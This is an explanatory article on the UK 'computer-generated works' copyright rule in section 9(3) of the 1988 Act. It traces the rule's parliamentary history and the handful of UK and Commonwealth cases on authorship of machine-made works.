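# Who owns what a computer makes: the computer-generated works rule in UK and Commonwealth copyright law, 1988 to 2026

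## What the rule says and the law around it

Copyright is the right to control who may copy, publish, perform or adapt a work such as a book, a picture, a song or a computer program. Most copyright laws assume a human author. Since 1988, UK law has also covered works that a computer produces without one. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (the 1988 Act), the author of such a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Ireland and New Zealand, among others, copied the rule. English courts have interpreted it once. In its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology), the UK government proposed repealing it.

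Suppose an employee of a tea company types a one-line request into an AI image service, which returns a picture of a heron at the edge of a lake. The company prints the picture on its boxes, and a month later a rival's boxes carry the same picture. Who, if anyone, can sue?

Many people believe that nobody owns what a computer makes. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes social media users who announced that they would take the character from a popular AI video, or an AI song, because AI works have no copyright. Guadamuz traces the belief to a series of American disputes and suspects that it is wrong even for some of these works, since their makers probably drew the characters by ordinary means before animating them with AI. For a picture that a machine did generate, the belief is roughly right in the United States, where only a natural person exercising creative choices can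 be an author.

In the UK the heron picture could fall under either of two regimes. If the employee shaped the picture closely enough, she is its author and the computer was her tool. Lawyers call the result a computer-assisted work, and ordinary copyright applies to it. If her one-line request contributed no more than an idea, the picture has no human author, and section 9(3) becomes relevant. For very short prompts the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024), leans towards the second reading. It compares the user to somebody who gives a novelist the broad outline of a plot, where the novelist alone is the author.

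### The copyright law the rule depends on

UK copyright arises automatically, without registration. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (2026) advises creators to keep clear records of when and how they made a work. American copyright also arises on creation, but owners can register a work to strengthen their position in court, and the US Copyright Office can refuse registration. Applicants with AI pictures have therefore forced that office to take a position on machine authorship. No British official has to do so, which means a judge will be the first person obliged to decide whether the tea company's heron has a UK copyright, and only if somebody sues.

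Section 1 of the 1988 Act divides the works it protects into two groups by applying the word "original" to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, but not to sound recordings, films, broadcasts or typographical arrangements (the page layout of a published edition). Lawyers call the first group authorial works and the second entrepreneurial works. Computer code is in the first group, as a kind of literary work.

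Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, explains originality as a particular relationship between a work and the person who claims to be its author, rather than as novelty. Under the test the UK took over from EU law, that relationship exists when the author has made free and creative choices that leave a personal mark on the work. Entrepreneurial works, such as sound recordings, do not have to be original in this sense. Copyright in them rewards investment, and a recording of birdsong qualifies as readily as one of a string quartet, provided it isn't just a copy of an earlier recording. The protection is narrower, however. Copyright in a recording of a song lets its owner stop others from copying that recording, but not from making new recordings of the same song.

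When an AI system generates a finished pop song, copyright protects the sound recording whether or not a human had any creative part in it. The melody and the words are authorial works, so copyright protects them only if they have a human author or fall under section 9(3). The rule therefore matters for text, pictures, code and musical compositions, but not for sound recordings or films as such.

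The author is the person who creates an authorial work, which means originating its expression. A person who dictates a letter is its author, rather than the secretary who takes it down. The author is normally the first owner of the copyright and can transfer it in signed writing. The main exception is that an employer is the first owner of a work an employee makes in the course of the job, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Paying for a work does not by itself make someone the copyright owner. If the tea company had commissioned the heron from a freelance illustrator, the illustrator would usually own the copyright, and the company might have only an implied licence to use the picture for its intended purpose.

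An AI system fits neither of these arrangements. The 1988 Act defines employment as employment under a contract of service or apprenticeship, which software cannot enter into. So the tea company cannot own the heron as it would own a staff illustrator's work. Its claim has to come through a human author, or through the person section 9(3) treats as the author. If that person is the employee who typed the request, the employment rule presumably gives the copyright to the company, though "made by an employee" is a slightly odd description of a picture that a machine made.

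These details can decide a case. In August 2026 the High Court ruled on a claim by the fashion seller Shein that its competitor Temu was liable for product photographs in listings by Temu's sellers. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Shein v Temu* (2026), Shein first complained of more than 8,000 web addresses, but later accepted that it did not know whether it owned the copyright in many of the photographs. By trial the dispute had narrowed to five sample listings. Shein's own employees had taken the photographs in four of them. A man connected with a supplier had commissioned those in the fifth, and Shein bought the copyright only later. Its claim on those photographs failed because the man had already let his cousin, who ran the Temu shop, use them. All the photographs had human photographers, whereas a claimant with a machine-made picture must also establish who counts as its author,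 on top of everything Shein had to prove.

### The words of the statute

The rule consists of two short provisions. One is a definition in section 178 of the 1988 Act, which treats a work as computer-generated when it is "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". The definition does not require the machine to be intelligent, sophisticated or able to learn. A table assembled by a simple program would qualify, so long as no person was its author.

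The other provision, section 9(3), supplies the missing author. It applies to a "literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work which is computer-generated", so it covers only authorial works. The author "shall be taken to be the person by whom the arrangements necessary ...", referred to below as the arranger.

The words "shall be taken to be" in section 9(3) create a legal fiction. Under section 9(1) an author is the person who creates a work. Parliament treated the arranger as the author, without pretending that the arranger had created anything, because ownership starts with the author. Section 178 requires that the work have no *human* author, but section 9(3) refers to a *person*, which in English law includes a company. An AI firm or a tea company can therefore at least claim to be the arranger.

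In the 1988 Act, the phrase about arrangements also applies to sound recordings. The author of a sound recording is its producer, whom section 178 defines as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making it. There the phrase means whoever organised the enterprise and took the financial risk. Section 9(3) thus uses a test from entrepreneurial works to find an author for authorial works, which must be original. This leads to the best-known difficulty with the rule, because the works it covers have no human author but must still be original, and courts now understand originality as a human quality. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls this an apparent contradiction. It thinks a court is unlikely to hold that the rule can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but concedes that without case law nobody can say what an original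 and wholly machine-made work would be.

Neither provision has changed since 1988. Regulations made in 1996 rewrote the neighbouring rules on films and sound recordings, so that a film's principal director now shares authorship with its producer, but they did not amend section 9(3).

### Who could be the arranger

The 1988 Act does not define "arrangements". A government white paper published two years earlier had identified three possible authors for a computer-generated work: the person who wrote the program, the person who originated the data, and the person who ran the computer. Modern AI systems have lengthened the list, because more businesses are involved in getting from the code to the finished picture. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer offers it to others as a service or product, and the user instructs it. The table applies the list to the heron.

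| Candidate | In the tea company's case | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The engineers who wrote the model's code | The software itself |
| Supplier of data | Photographers and artists whose pictures trained the model | The examples behind every heron the model can draw |
| Developer | The firm that built the model | Choice of training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions |
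| Deployer | The firm that runs the image service | Access, computing power, limits on what users can ask for |
| User | The employee | The request, and the decision to keep this result |
| Payer | The tea company | The subscription and the employee's wages |

Sometimes one business holds several of these roles, as when a developer runs its own image service. In other cases the roles are split. Goold gives the example of *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which Christie's sold in October 2018 for $432,500 against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. Robbie Barrat, then 19, had written the algorithm. A French collective called Obvious Art fed it 30,000 portraits by other people, chose a frame for the result and added a line of code in the corner as a signature. The programmer, data suppliers and users were all different people, and the picture was valuable enough to make its ownership worth disputing.

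When Goold wrote, scholars mostly disagreed over whether the programmer or the user was the arranger. The government has since favoured the user, at least for general-purpose AI that responds to prompts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thinks the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt, though its view does not bind a court. That view is easy to apply to the heron, because somebody asked for it. It is harder to apply to autonomous agents that produce work without meaningful human direction, which is where the law firm Proskauer sees the unsettled question. If the tea company had put an agent in charge of its marketing for a year, and the agent had added a bird to the boxes without being asked, the company would have no prompt for a heron to point to. It would have to rely on something more remote, such as setting up the agent or paying for it.

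### Ownership and liability

Being "responsible" for what an AI system makes can mean owning the output or being liable for the harm it does. The owner may license the output, sell it, or sue a rival for copying it. Section 9(3) settles only ownership. It makes the arranger an author, from which ownership follows, but imposes no duty or liability on the arranger.

Suppose the heron matches a wildlife photographer's picture almost exactly, and she wants to sue. She needs to find someone who copied her picture or authorised the copying, and knowing who the arranger was doesn't help her. The Shein case involved a similar inquiry. For the photographs taken by Shein's own staff, the case depended on whether Temu was liable for what its sellers uploaded. The Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that the judge considered whether Temu knew of specific infringing material, whether it had encouraged or promoted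 infringement, and how it had acted after complaints. None of those points depended on who had taken the photographs or arranged for them to exist, and the judge rejected the claims.

Litigation over generative AI has so far concentrated on liability. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court that Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, had infringed its copyright. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by Pinsent Masons, describes the appeal that followed in November 2026. Getty's complaint is about what an AI company did with other people's pictures, which is a separate matter from who owns the pictures an image generator produces.

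### A rule with almost no case law

Legislators in most countries are still arguing over who, if anyone, should own machine-made work. The UK chose a rule in 1988, decades before computers could generate pictures from descriptions, and that rule is still in force. In 38 years there has been only one English decision on it, *Nova v Mazooma*, a dispute between makers of video games. Courts in other countries that copied the rule have hardly tested it.

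The scant record of the rule's use could have several explanations. Judges may rarely have needed it. *Time to repeal section 9(3)* (2025), which draws on archival research into the provision's drafting, argues that courts have been willing to extend ordinary copyright to highly automated outputs, leaving fewer and fewer works for section 9(3) to cover. It may also be that hardly anyone relied on the rule, and the government's consultation found minimal evidence of use. The lack of a register probably contributes as well, since nobody has to apply for the right and there is no record of it until someone litigates.

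The works the rule was made for may also have been scarce until a few years ago. Guadamuz reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in 2026, up from 25% in 2024. Human engineers direct and revise much of that code and may well be its authors, so the figure does not measure computer-generated works in the legal sense, but it indicates how recently the question became a large one. For most of the rule's history, the developer, the deployer and the user of a modern AI system did not exist as separate parties with competing claims, and no English court has yet had to choose between them.

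## How the rule was made, 1977 to 1988

The 1988 Act replaced the Copyright Act 1956, which had no rule about the authorship of computer output. In April 1986 the government said in a white paper setting out its planned policy that copyright law did not need such a rule, but the Bill it published eighteen months later contained one.

### The computer as a tool

In the mid-1970s a committee under Mr Justice Whitford, a High Court judge, reviewed all of copyright and design law for the government. Its report, *Copyright and designs law* (1977), included a chapter on computers. The committee regarded a computer as a tool and saw no need for special treatment. It considered the author of the output to be whoever had devised the instructions and supplied the data, and if those were different people, they might be joint authors.

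The government was slow to act on the report, which was published on 3 March 1977 according to Hansard (1977), the official record of parliamentary debates. A year later, more than 100 of those who had given evidence to the committee had sent in comments, and a minister had allowed some organisations extra time because the issues were complex (Hansard, 1978). In 1981 the government raised the question of computer output again in a green paper, or consultation document, called *Reform of the Law relating to Copyright, Designs and Performers' Protection*. Abroad, a committee of government experts also considered who should count as the author of such work. It thought a programmer could be a co-author only by contributing creatively to the final product, and it too concluded that neither national laws nor the copyright treaties needed to change.

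An English court faced the question in 1985, in *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post*. Express Newspapers ran a prize competition in which it gave out cards, each printed with a sequence of five letters, and published grids of letters in its papers so that readers could check whether they had won. Rival newspapers reprinted the grids so that their own readers could check their cards without buying an Express title. Express Newspapers sued for copyright infringement.

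The rivals did not dispute that they would have infringed any copyright in the grids, but they denied that any existed. The grids could qualify only as literary works, which included tables under the 1956 Act. Earlier cases had protected mathematical tables because somebody had put skill and labour into working them out. A computer had produced the letters in these grids, and the rivals argued that a computer's output had no author.

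Whitford himself was the judge, and he rejected the argument. A programmer named Ertel had started to work out the grids with pencil and paper, then written a program to save himself an enormous amount of labour. Whitford J held that the computer was only the tool that carried out Ertel's instructions. He said that calling it the author was as unrealistic as saying that a pen, rather than the person holding it, writes a letter.

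Ertel's program was made only to produce these grids, and he could have made them himself, more slowly. The pen comparison is convincing on those facts, but less so for a machine whose output nobody has planned, which Whitford J did not have to consider. The case established that the 1956 Act could handle at least some computer output, where a court could identify a person who had done the work.

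The government took the same position a year later in its white paper, *Intellectual Property and Innovation*. It named three possible authors, the programmer, the supplier of data and the operator, but declined to choose between them. As Goold recounts, the government had considered the responses to the green paper and found that "no practical problems arise from the absence of specific authorship provisions". Courts would ask, as usual, who, if anyone, had provided the essential skill and labour. If nobody had, the government thought there was no work that deserved copyright.

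The white paper therefore did have an answer for a work without a human author: anyone could copy it.

### The Bill of October 1987

Lord Beaverbrook, a government spokesman in the House of Lords, introduced the copyright Bill on 28 October 1987. The formal statement of its purposes, which Hansard (1987) reproduces, covers performers, designs, patents, trade marks and the fraudulent reception of programmes, but not computers. Tech Monitor reported in the week after the Bill was published that it included a "provision for assigning authorship of computer-generated work". So the rule was in the government's own text from the beginning, rather than added by amendment.

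The parliamentary debates do not show why the government changed its mind. Kenneth Clarke, the minister who opened the Commons debate in April 1988, came closest to explaining it when he told MPs that the government had "changed certain ideas about policy even since the White Paper" (Hansard, 1988). He did not say which ideas, and the only reversal he then discussed at any length was the decision to drop a levy on blank cassette tapes. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* describes the lobbying behind the provision, which suggests that the decisive arguments took place between interest groups and officials before Parliament saw a draft.

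The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology quotes Lord Young of Graffham, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, explaining the rule's purpose to the Lords on 12 November 1987. He called the Bill the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and he wanted it to give firms the confidence to invest in such systems. The department adds that the rule was also meant for statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a particular problem. People at the time thought such material valuable but were unsure whether copyright covered it.

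This purpose is compatible with the white paper's finding that the lack of a rule had caused no practical problems so far, because Lord Young was talking about systems that firms had yet to build. But Parliament was therefore legislating for an expected problem rather than one that anybody had run into. In the only English dispute of this kind that had reached judgment, over the Express grids, the claimant had won under the old law.

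The opposition did not object. Goold quotes the Labour spokesman Bryan Gould praising the government for getting to grips with computer-generated works "ahead of anybody else in the world". Clarke told MPs that the Bill tried to anticipate future developments where it could, and that the House would not want to return to the subject for some time.

### "Original" stays in

The Lords began examining the Bill in detail on 30 November 1987. The first amendment, which Lord Williams of Elvel moved from the Labour front bench, would have deleted the word "original" from clause 1, the list of works that copyright protects (Hansard 1987). Other peers strongly opposed it. Lord Denning, the most famous English judge of his time, called the word essential, according to Hansard's *Copyright Designs and Patents Bill HL*. A peer later proposed the opposite change, which would have required sound recordings,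 films and the other listed works to be original as well. The minister replied only that the word did not traditionally apply to them.

The amendment failed, and the word "original" stayed where it was. This mattered for the computer rule because clause 9(3) dealt only with authorial works, the group to which "original" applied. If the amendment had passed, a machine-made text would not have needed an original contribution from anyone, and the apparent contradiction that now troubles the government would not have arisen in its present form.

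### Who is the one person?

Clause 9, on authorship, came up the same evening. Peers proposed amendments on photographs, sound recordings, films, page layouts, works of unknown authorship and the pay of employees who create valuable works, but none of these concerned subsection (3), the computer rule. That rule borrowed its central phrase from the provision on films and recordings just above it, so the argument over that provision is the closest Parliament came to debating what "arrangements" means.

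The phrase came from the 1956 Act, which used it for films. For other machine-made works, the older law had often given copyright to whoever owned the materials. The table lists the changes as peers and ministers described them in Hansard (1987).

| Work | First owner under the 1956 Act | First owner under the 1987 Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Owner of the film in the camera | The person who creates the photograph |
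| Sound recording | Owner of the tape | The person who makes the necessary arrangements |
| Film | The person who makes the necessary arrangements | The same |
| Page layout of a published edition | The publisher | The same |
| Computer-generated work | No specific rule | The person who makes the necessary arrangements |

Lord Kilbracken, a journalist and photographer, thought the old rule on photographs was odd. If he asked his brother to buy him a roll of film before he left for Yemen, he said, his brother would own the copyright in the pictures. The Bill stopped basing copyright on who owned the materials. It gave copyright in photographs to their creators and extended the rule for cinema films to sound recordings and computer-generated works.

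Kilbracken wanted the Bill to state that the author of a photograph is the photographer. Beaverbrook refused, because the person who operates the camera isn't always the one who makes the picture. A professional might set up the lights, props and camera position and leave an assistant to press the button. Merely mechanical acts, such as developing a negative in the ordinary way, did not count as creating, but inventive work in the darkroom might. Lord Lloyd of Hampstead thought a court would have no difficulty with the case of the assistant, because the photographer was the one "functionally organising the whole operation".

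This exchange helps to clarify who counts as the arranger. Someone who arranges a scene so that the camera records a picture they devised is the photograph's author in the ordinary sense. By the same reasoning, a person who controls a computer closely enough to determine what it draws is the author of the drawing. The arrangements in clause 9(3) must therefore be those that bring a work into existence without shaping its expression. Film production offered an example, because a producer could organise and finance a film and leave the creative decisions to others.

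Lord Morton of Shuna, a Labour peer and Scottish lawyer, doubted that the film example was as clear as ministers supposed. He and Lord Williams had proposed giving a film's director a share in its copyright. Using *Moby Dick* as his example, he asked, "Who is the one person who makes those arrangements?" It might be the producer, the director or a company such as Warner Bros. He thought the law should name somebody and let the parties change that by contract.

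Beaverbrook said that the approach worked satisfactorily for films, though he did not say who had made the arrangements for *Moby Dick*. He thought a copyright for the director would be unfair to the person who had "made and paid for" the arrangements and had already negotiated the director's fee. For sound recordings, he said that when a record company commissions an independent studio, the company, not the studio, makes the necessary arrangements. The operator of an AI image service resembles the studio, since it supplies the model and computing power much as the studio supplies the room, equipment and engineers. The comparison therefore favours the user of an AI system over the firm that runs it. It is weaker where the user contributes only a single sentence and a small subscription, since a record company also chooses the musicians, pays for the session and bears the loss if the record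 fails.

Some peers defended the film rule because it produced a single owner. Another of Lord Morton's amendments would have given copyright in a page layout to its designer instead of the publisher. Lord Howie of Troon, who had worked on magazines, said the original designer, the art editor, the typesetter and even the printer might then have a claim. He said the choice was between one author, "which is sensible, or a multiplicity of authors, which is absurd", and described the publisher in the words of the film rule, as the man who makes the necessary arrangements. Lord Willis, a scriptwriter, joked that the taxi driver who took the typographer to the printing works would be asking for a royalty next. Beaverbrook agreed with them and added that the right protects the publisher's investment.

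The white paper's three candidates for authorship posed the same difficulty for computer output. Clause 9(3) avoided a long list of co-authors by treating whoever had organised the work as its author, but it did not specify which candidate that would usually be, and no peer asked. Lord Lloyd was untroubled by the vagueness in the case of films because he thought it "inconceivable" that anyone would make one without first settling who owned the copyright, in which case the statute would rarely need to provide an answer.

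Lord Morton and Lord Kilbracken both warned that a minister's assurances would be worthless in court, because judges could not take account of what was said in debate. That was the law in 1987, but in *Pepper v Hart* (1992) the judges of the House of Lords relaxed the ban. A court may now consult a clear statement by the minister responsible for a Bill if the wording is ambiguous. A lawyer could therefore try to rely on Beaverbrook's remark about record companies, but only by analogy at best, because he was explaining the subsection on recordings and films and did not mention computers.

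### An author without creative effort

In February 1988 the government returned to computer-generated works with an amendment excluding them from moral rights, which are an author's personal rights to be named and to object to distortion of the work. Peers had just debated whether an artist who signs a painting thereby claims the right to be named, and had voted 100 to 111 on the point. According to Hansard's *Copyright Designs and Patents Bill HL*, only the minister spoke on the computer-generated works amendment before it passed.

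Beaverbrook's short speech is nonetheless the clearest account of the arranger in the debates. He said that moral rights reflect the personal nature of creative effort, and that the person who undertakes the arrangements "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". This confirms the distinction that emerges from the debate on photographs. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "original", which the Lords had insisted on keeping three months earlier, because the government was promising copyright in original works to a person who, by its own account, had put nothing creative into them. The test of originality at the time was skill and labour, so an arranger might have met it by hard work alone. Ministers did not say whether they were relying on that.

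The Bill returned from the Commons to the Lords with amendments on 2 November 1988. Several concerned how long copyright lasts. The term for an ordinary book or picture was then the author's life plus 50 years, whereas a computer-generated work was to be protected for 50 years from its making. Lord Young said the two needed separate treatment because a computer-generated work "by definition, has no human author" and its legal author "will in many cases be a corporate body" (Hansard 1988). The Bill allowed people to copy an old work if they could not identify its author and could reasonably assume that the author had died more than 50 years before. That test made no sense for a company, so Lord Young's amendment added a second ground, a reasonable assumption that the copyright had expired.

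Another amendment that day removed the "a" from the Bill's definition of a computer-generated work as one generated by "a computer". Lord Young said it should not matter "whether one computer is used, or several" (Hansard, 1988). The definition has read "generated by computer" ever since. It therefore covers a picture that passes through several AI systems on several machines, as long as no human is its author. The Act received royal assent on 15 November 1988.

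### What the drafters had in mind

The government's examples all came from organisations with their own computers. In the 1980s a national weather service collected the readings from its stations, employed programmers, owned the computer and paid for all of it. If the computer drew a forecast map that had no human author, nobody would have needed to ask which of the white paper's three candidates had made the arrangements, because the programmer, the data supplier and the operator all worked for the same body. Lord Young evidently had such bodies in mind when he said the author would often be corporate. The film and record companies in the Lords debate were similar, since each had a budget, a set of contracts and somebody in charge.

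The expense of producing these works also mattered. Lord Young presented the rule as protection for investment, which would make little sense if they had been cheap to make. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepts that making them may have been challenging and costly at the time, and contrasts this with today's systems, which can produce them in large quantities at very little cost.

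It is harder to show that the drafters expected only a modest number of works, since nobody discussed numbers in the exchanges on authorship, moral rights and duration. It is a fair inference from the examples, and from how readily ministers offered 50 years of protection to every qualifying work. The Express case had already shown that a program could produce material far faster than a person with a pencil, but it had not shown a member of the public using one to do so. Ertel had to write a program before he had a single grid, and the newspaper needed a programmer to run its competition.

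The heron on the tea boxes would have been a strange case to the ministers of 1988, because the people who contributed to it work for different organisations or for none. Lord Lloyd assumed that the parties would have settled ownership in advance, but only some of these contributors have. The tea company has an agreement with the image service but none with the photographers whose pictures trained the model, who may not know that anyone used their work.

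## The "no human author" condition and the one English decision

A court can apply section 9(3) only after deciding that a work has no human author. This condition, in section 178, covers everyone who contributed. If the employee's one-line request was too slight to make her the author of the tea company's heron, the court would still have to rule out the engineers who built the image model and the artists whose pictures trained it. If any of them is the author, it does not matter who made the arrangements for creating the work.

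The 1988 Act does not say how much a person must contribute to count as an author, so judges have had to distinguish computer-assisted from computer-generated works case by case. Both kinds of work can have copyright in the UK, but they may have different owners, and their protection lasts for different periods.

### The gasket codes

South Africa's main appeal court tried to draw the line in 1995, in a dispute between Payen and Bovic, two competing sellers of gaskets, the seals between engine parts. Payen identified each gasket by a code of two letters and three digits, so AF 240 was a cylinder head gasket for an Alfa Romeo 1300. Bovic printed the same codes in its own catalogues and price lists, and Payen sued for infringement of copyright in its catalogue. Bovic argued that the trade could no longer manage without the codes.

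Schutz (1995) recounted in *Payen Components South Africa Ltd. v Bovic Gaskets CC and Others* that the codes came from related companies in England. A manager named Machin worked out the mathematical basis of a new numbering system and set it down in an outline table. Butler, the chief systems analyst, used the table to write a program that replaced old numbers with new ones. Colleagues checked and rearranged the data on the old numbers, then fed it into the computer, which generated most of the codes. When an old number was not in the standard format, the technical staff worked out the new one by hand. The computer's 1971 printout became the basis of a master catalogue in October 1972, and all later catalogues followed from that.

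Bovic's counsel argued that the list had no human author because a program Butler had written produced it. He said Payen could not rely on the program itself because nobody had copied it. South Africa had adopted a version of the UK rule by 1995, but the codes dated from 1971 and 1972, so the court had to apply an older statute. Under that statute, nobody would have owned the codes if the computer had been their author, which made the argument more dangerous to Payen than it would have been under the 1988 Act.

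Schutz JA accepted that computer-assisted works differ from computer-generated works, and took his account of the difference from two English textbooks. One, by Dworkin, gave the example of a machine that composes music to order in the style of a known composer. Its operator may do too little to be the author, and it would be inconvenient to give the programmer the copyright in every tune that buyers make with the program. The other, by Laddie, Prescott and Vitoria, imagined a computer that takes readings from weather instruments and prints a chart on demand. The programmer, who may have died years ago, is in a sense responsible for the chart, but so is the inventor of the barometer. The three writers thought a work might have no human author if the human contribution was "too trivial or not sufficiently related to the work that has emerged".

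Schutz JA complained that Payen's evidence was extremely sparse at critical points, and remarked that "computer literacy is not to be assumed in persons over 50", a group that included most judges. He nevertheless found enough evidence to prove that the gasket codes had a human author. Once the computer had its data, the remaining work was essentially arithmetic, with a requirement that no number appear twice. Payen therefore had copyright in its catalogue, and Bovic had infringed it.

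This is a short explanation for the central point in the case, and Schutz JA did not say whether the author was Butler or someone else involved. He did not need to, because they all worked for companies whose rights had passed to Payen's side.

His reasoning is still useful because it shows that a work can have a human author even if nobody knew in advance what each part of it would be. Butler presumably could not have said which number a particular gasket would get before he ran the program, just as Ertel, the programmer in the Express Newspapers case, did not know what each of his grids would contain. But people had set the rules, and the computer applied them. The staff could have done the same job by hand, and did so for the awkward numbers.

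The same court, by then called the Supreme Court of Appeal, went a little further in *Haupt t/a Softcopy v Brewers Marketing Intelligence (Pty) Ltd and Others* (2006). A programmer named Coetzee had written software for analysing surveys of newspaper readers, listeners and viewers. The court adopted the UK definition and applied it to the databases that went with the software. Coetzee had made some of the empty tables with a commercial programming tool, choosing the number and width of the columns and the names of the fields. The court compared this to typing a document on a word processor.

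The authorship of other databases was less clear, because Coetzee's programs had filled them by converting and sorting survey data that other people had collected. The court held that he was their author too. It saw no sense in separating their structure from their contents, and treated each database as a single work that Coetzee had created with the help of his programs.

Because of this finding, Haupt, the businessman who had commissioned the software, won only part of his claim. He won the copyright in the programs, because South African law gives that to whoever controls the making of a program. Coetzee, who had made the databases, won the copyright in them. If the court had called the databases computer-generated, Haupt could have argued that he had made the necessary arrangements, since he had instructed and paid Coetzee and marketed the result.

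### Pocket Money

The one English decision on section 9(3) concerns Pocket Money, a coin-operated pool game that the British company Nova launched in 2002. Orders exceeded £2 million in the first six months. Nova sued the makers of two later pool games, Jackpot Pool and Trick Shot, and the case went to a twelve-day trial in November 2005.

Kitchin (2006) described the game in *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* after playing it in court. The player puts in a £1 coin and sees a pool table from above. Turning a knob swings the cue around the white ball, and a row of dots shows the direction of the shot. A power bar rises and falls in time with the cue as it moves in and out, and the strength of the shot depends on when the player presses the button. Potted balls add money to a purse, which the player can win in a second round.

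Nova's director, Mr Jones, designed the game and wrote its software. He drew the graphics as bitmaps (images stored as a grid of coloured dots), using a mouse and the on-screen brushes and pencils in Adobe Photoshop. Kitchin J readily found that the graphics were artistic works, because they looked much like paintings or drawings.

But a player never sees the bitmaps on their own. The program lays the balls, the cue and other items over the image of the table. It has many images of the cue, each at a different angle, and selects the one that matches the position of the knob. A rapid series of the resulting composite frames makes the cue appear to move. Nova alleged that its rivals had reproduced these composite frames, not any particular bitmap, so the judge had to consider who was the author of the frames.

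He answered in only a few sentences. He said the frames "were created by Mr Jones or by the computer program which he wrote". Section 9(3) applied "in so far as" each frame was computer-generated, and Jones was then the arranger because he had devised the appearance of the game's elements and the rules and logic that produced each frame, and had written the program.

The player's actions partly determined what appeared on the screen, but Kitchin J held that the player was not an author of the frames, because the player's input was "not artistic in nature" and involved no artistic skill or labour. He also held that the player had not undertaken any of the necessary arrangements, and had only played the game.

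Kitchin J wrote this passage about the player, at paragraph 106 of the trial judgment. Some commentators misattribute it to Lord Justice Jacob, who sat on the later appeal.

### Why was Jones not simply the author?

The finding about Jones fits oddly with the reasons for it. Jones had drawn the table, the balls and the cue at every angle, and had decided how the program should put them together. Ertel had only written a program to arrange letters, yet he was the author of his grids. On that approach, Jones was the human author of the frames and the computer was his tool, so section 9(3) did not apply to them.

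One objection to treating Jones as the author is that he cannot have seen or imagined every frame, since the game arranged the balls at random and each player took different shots. Somebody who carves a set of rubber stamps is not the author of every picture that a child makes with them. But the child decides where the stamps go, whereas Jones's rules mostly determined where the images went in Pocket Money, and the player could affect the picture only in ways that Jones had provided for.

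Kitchin J's treatment of the player also points towards Jones as a human author. He asked whether the player had contributed artistic skill or labour, which is a test of authorship. Jones plainly passes it, because he drew the pictures. He is the only arranger an English court has ever identified, yet he does not fit Lord Beaverbrook's description of the arranger as somebody who makes no personal, creative effort.

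The best explanation is probably that the judge did not have to choose. Jones was the author either in the ordinary sense or through section 9(3), and the rest of Nova's case was the same either way. The defendants did not dispute that the frames were artistic works, so Kitchin J said he would deal with the subject briefly. He also said that, for this part of the analysis, he would assume that Jones had done all the creative work, although the defendants alleged that Jones had taken ideas from elsewhere and had help from other people.

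Kitchin J held that if the composite frames had no human author, Jones was the arranger. Later descriptions of the case often omit this condition. *Computer software copyright*, by the law firm CMS, reports that each composite frame was a computer-generated work. *The player, the programmer and the AI* (Farmaki, 2023) is more accurate in saying that litigants have raised the protection of such works under section 9(3) only "tangentially" in one case.

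The more recent case of *THJ v Sheridan* (Arnold, 2023) suggests that a court today would be inclined to treat somebody like Jones as the human author. It concerned software that displays the prices and risks of financial options. The developer, Mr Mitchell, fell out with his business partner, Mr Sheridan, who ran classes for traders and kept showing the software's charts after his licence ended. Every chart depended on market data and on what the user asked to see.

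Both sides relied on section 9(3) in their written cases. Mitchell claimed both that he was the author of the charts under that provision and that they were his own intellectual creation. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a chart that is a person's intellectual creation has a human author. Sheridan replied that any creativity came from the user who chose the option and the period, and that the user was therefore the arranger. The parties' agreed list of issues for trial included the question of who was the author "under section 9(3)".

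Neither the trial judge nor the Court of Appeal used the provision to resolve the dispute. The trial judge accepted that the user and the program together produced each image, but thought it resulted mainly from Mitchell's algorithms and found that Mitchell was the author. By the time of the appeal, Sheridan's side no longer disputed that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original. Arnold LJ found originality in Mitchell's own creative choices about layout, fonts and colours, though he thought the degree of creativity was so low that only a close copy would infringe.

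Mitchell had drawn less than Jones. He had arranged components from a commercial library, and market data supplied the rest. If he was the author of charts he had never seen, it is difficult to see why Jones was not the author of the frames. Arnold LJ also held that the intellectual creation test for originality has replaced the skill-and-labour test that Kitchin J had applied, and that the new test is more demanding. A person whose contribution was laborious but not creative may no longer qualify as an author. So the change could move some works, such as Payen's gasket codes, out of the computer-assisted category, although Jones's drawings would surely stay in it.

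### The appeal in 2007, and the weight of the decision

Nova lost at trial. Kitchin J found that the makers of the rival games had taken some features from Pocket Money (four in one game and five in the other, according to CMS), but that these were only general ideas, such as making the cue pulse in time with the power meter. Copyright does not protect ideas of that kind, and the rival screens looked quite different.

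The Court of Appeal dismissed Nova's appeal on 14 March 2007. Nova had dropped its claims that the game was a dramatic work and a film, and both sides agreed that the individual frames could have copyright as graphic works. Nova argued instead that the series of frames showing the movement of the cue and the meter was a further artistic work. As SCL's *Pool Cues and Computer Games* (2007) explains, Jacob LJ rejected this because all the examples of graphic works in the 1988 Act are static. A series of drawings is a series of works, not an additional one. He gave the example of a cartoon in which Felix the Cat runs off a cliff, looks down and only then falls. An artist who draws Donald Duck doing the same does not infringe the copyright in the drawings of Felix.

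The other grounds of appeal concerned the program and the design notes. Nova argued that copyright in software should extend to the ideas in it, at least where they were not commonplace. Jacob LJ disagreed and refused to refer the point to the European Court of Justice because he thought it was so clear. In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd and others* he warned that protecting such general ideas would make copyright "an instrument of oppression rather than the incentive for creation".

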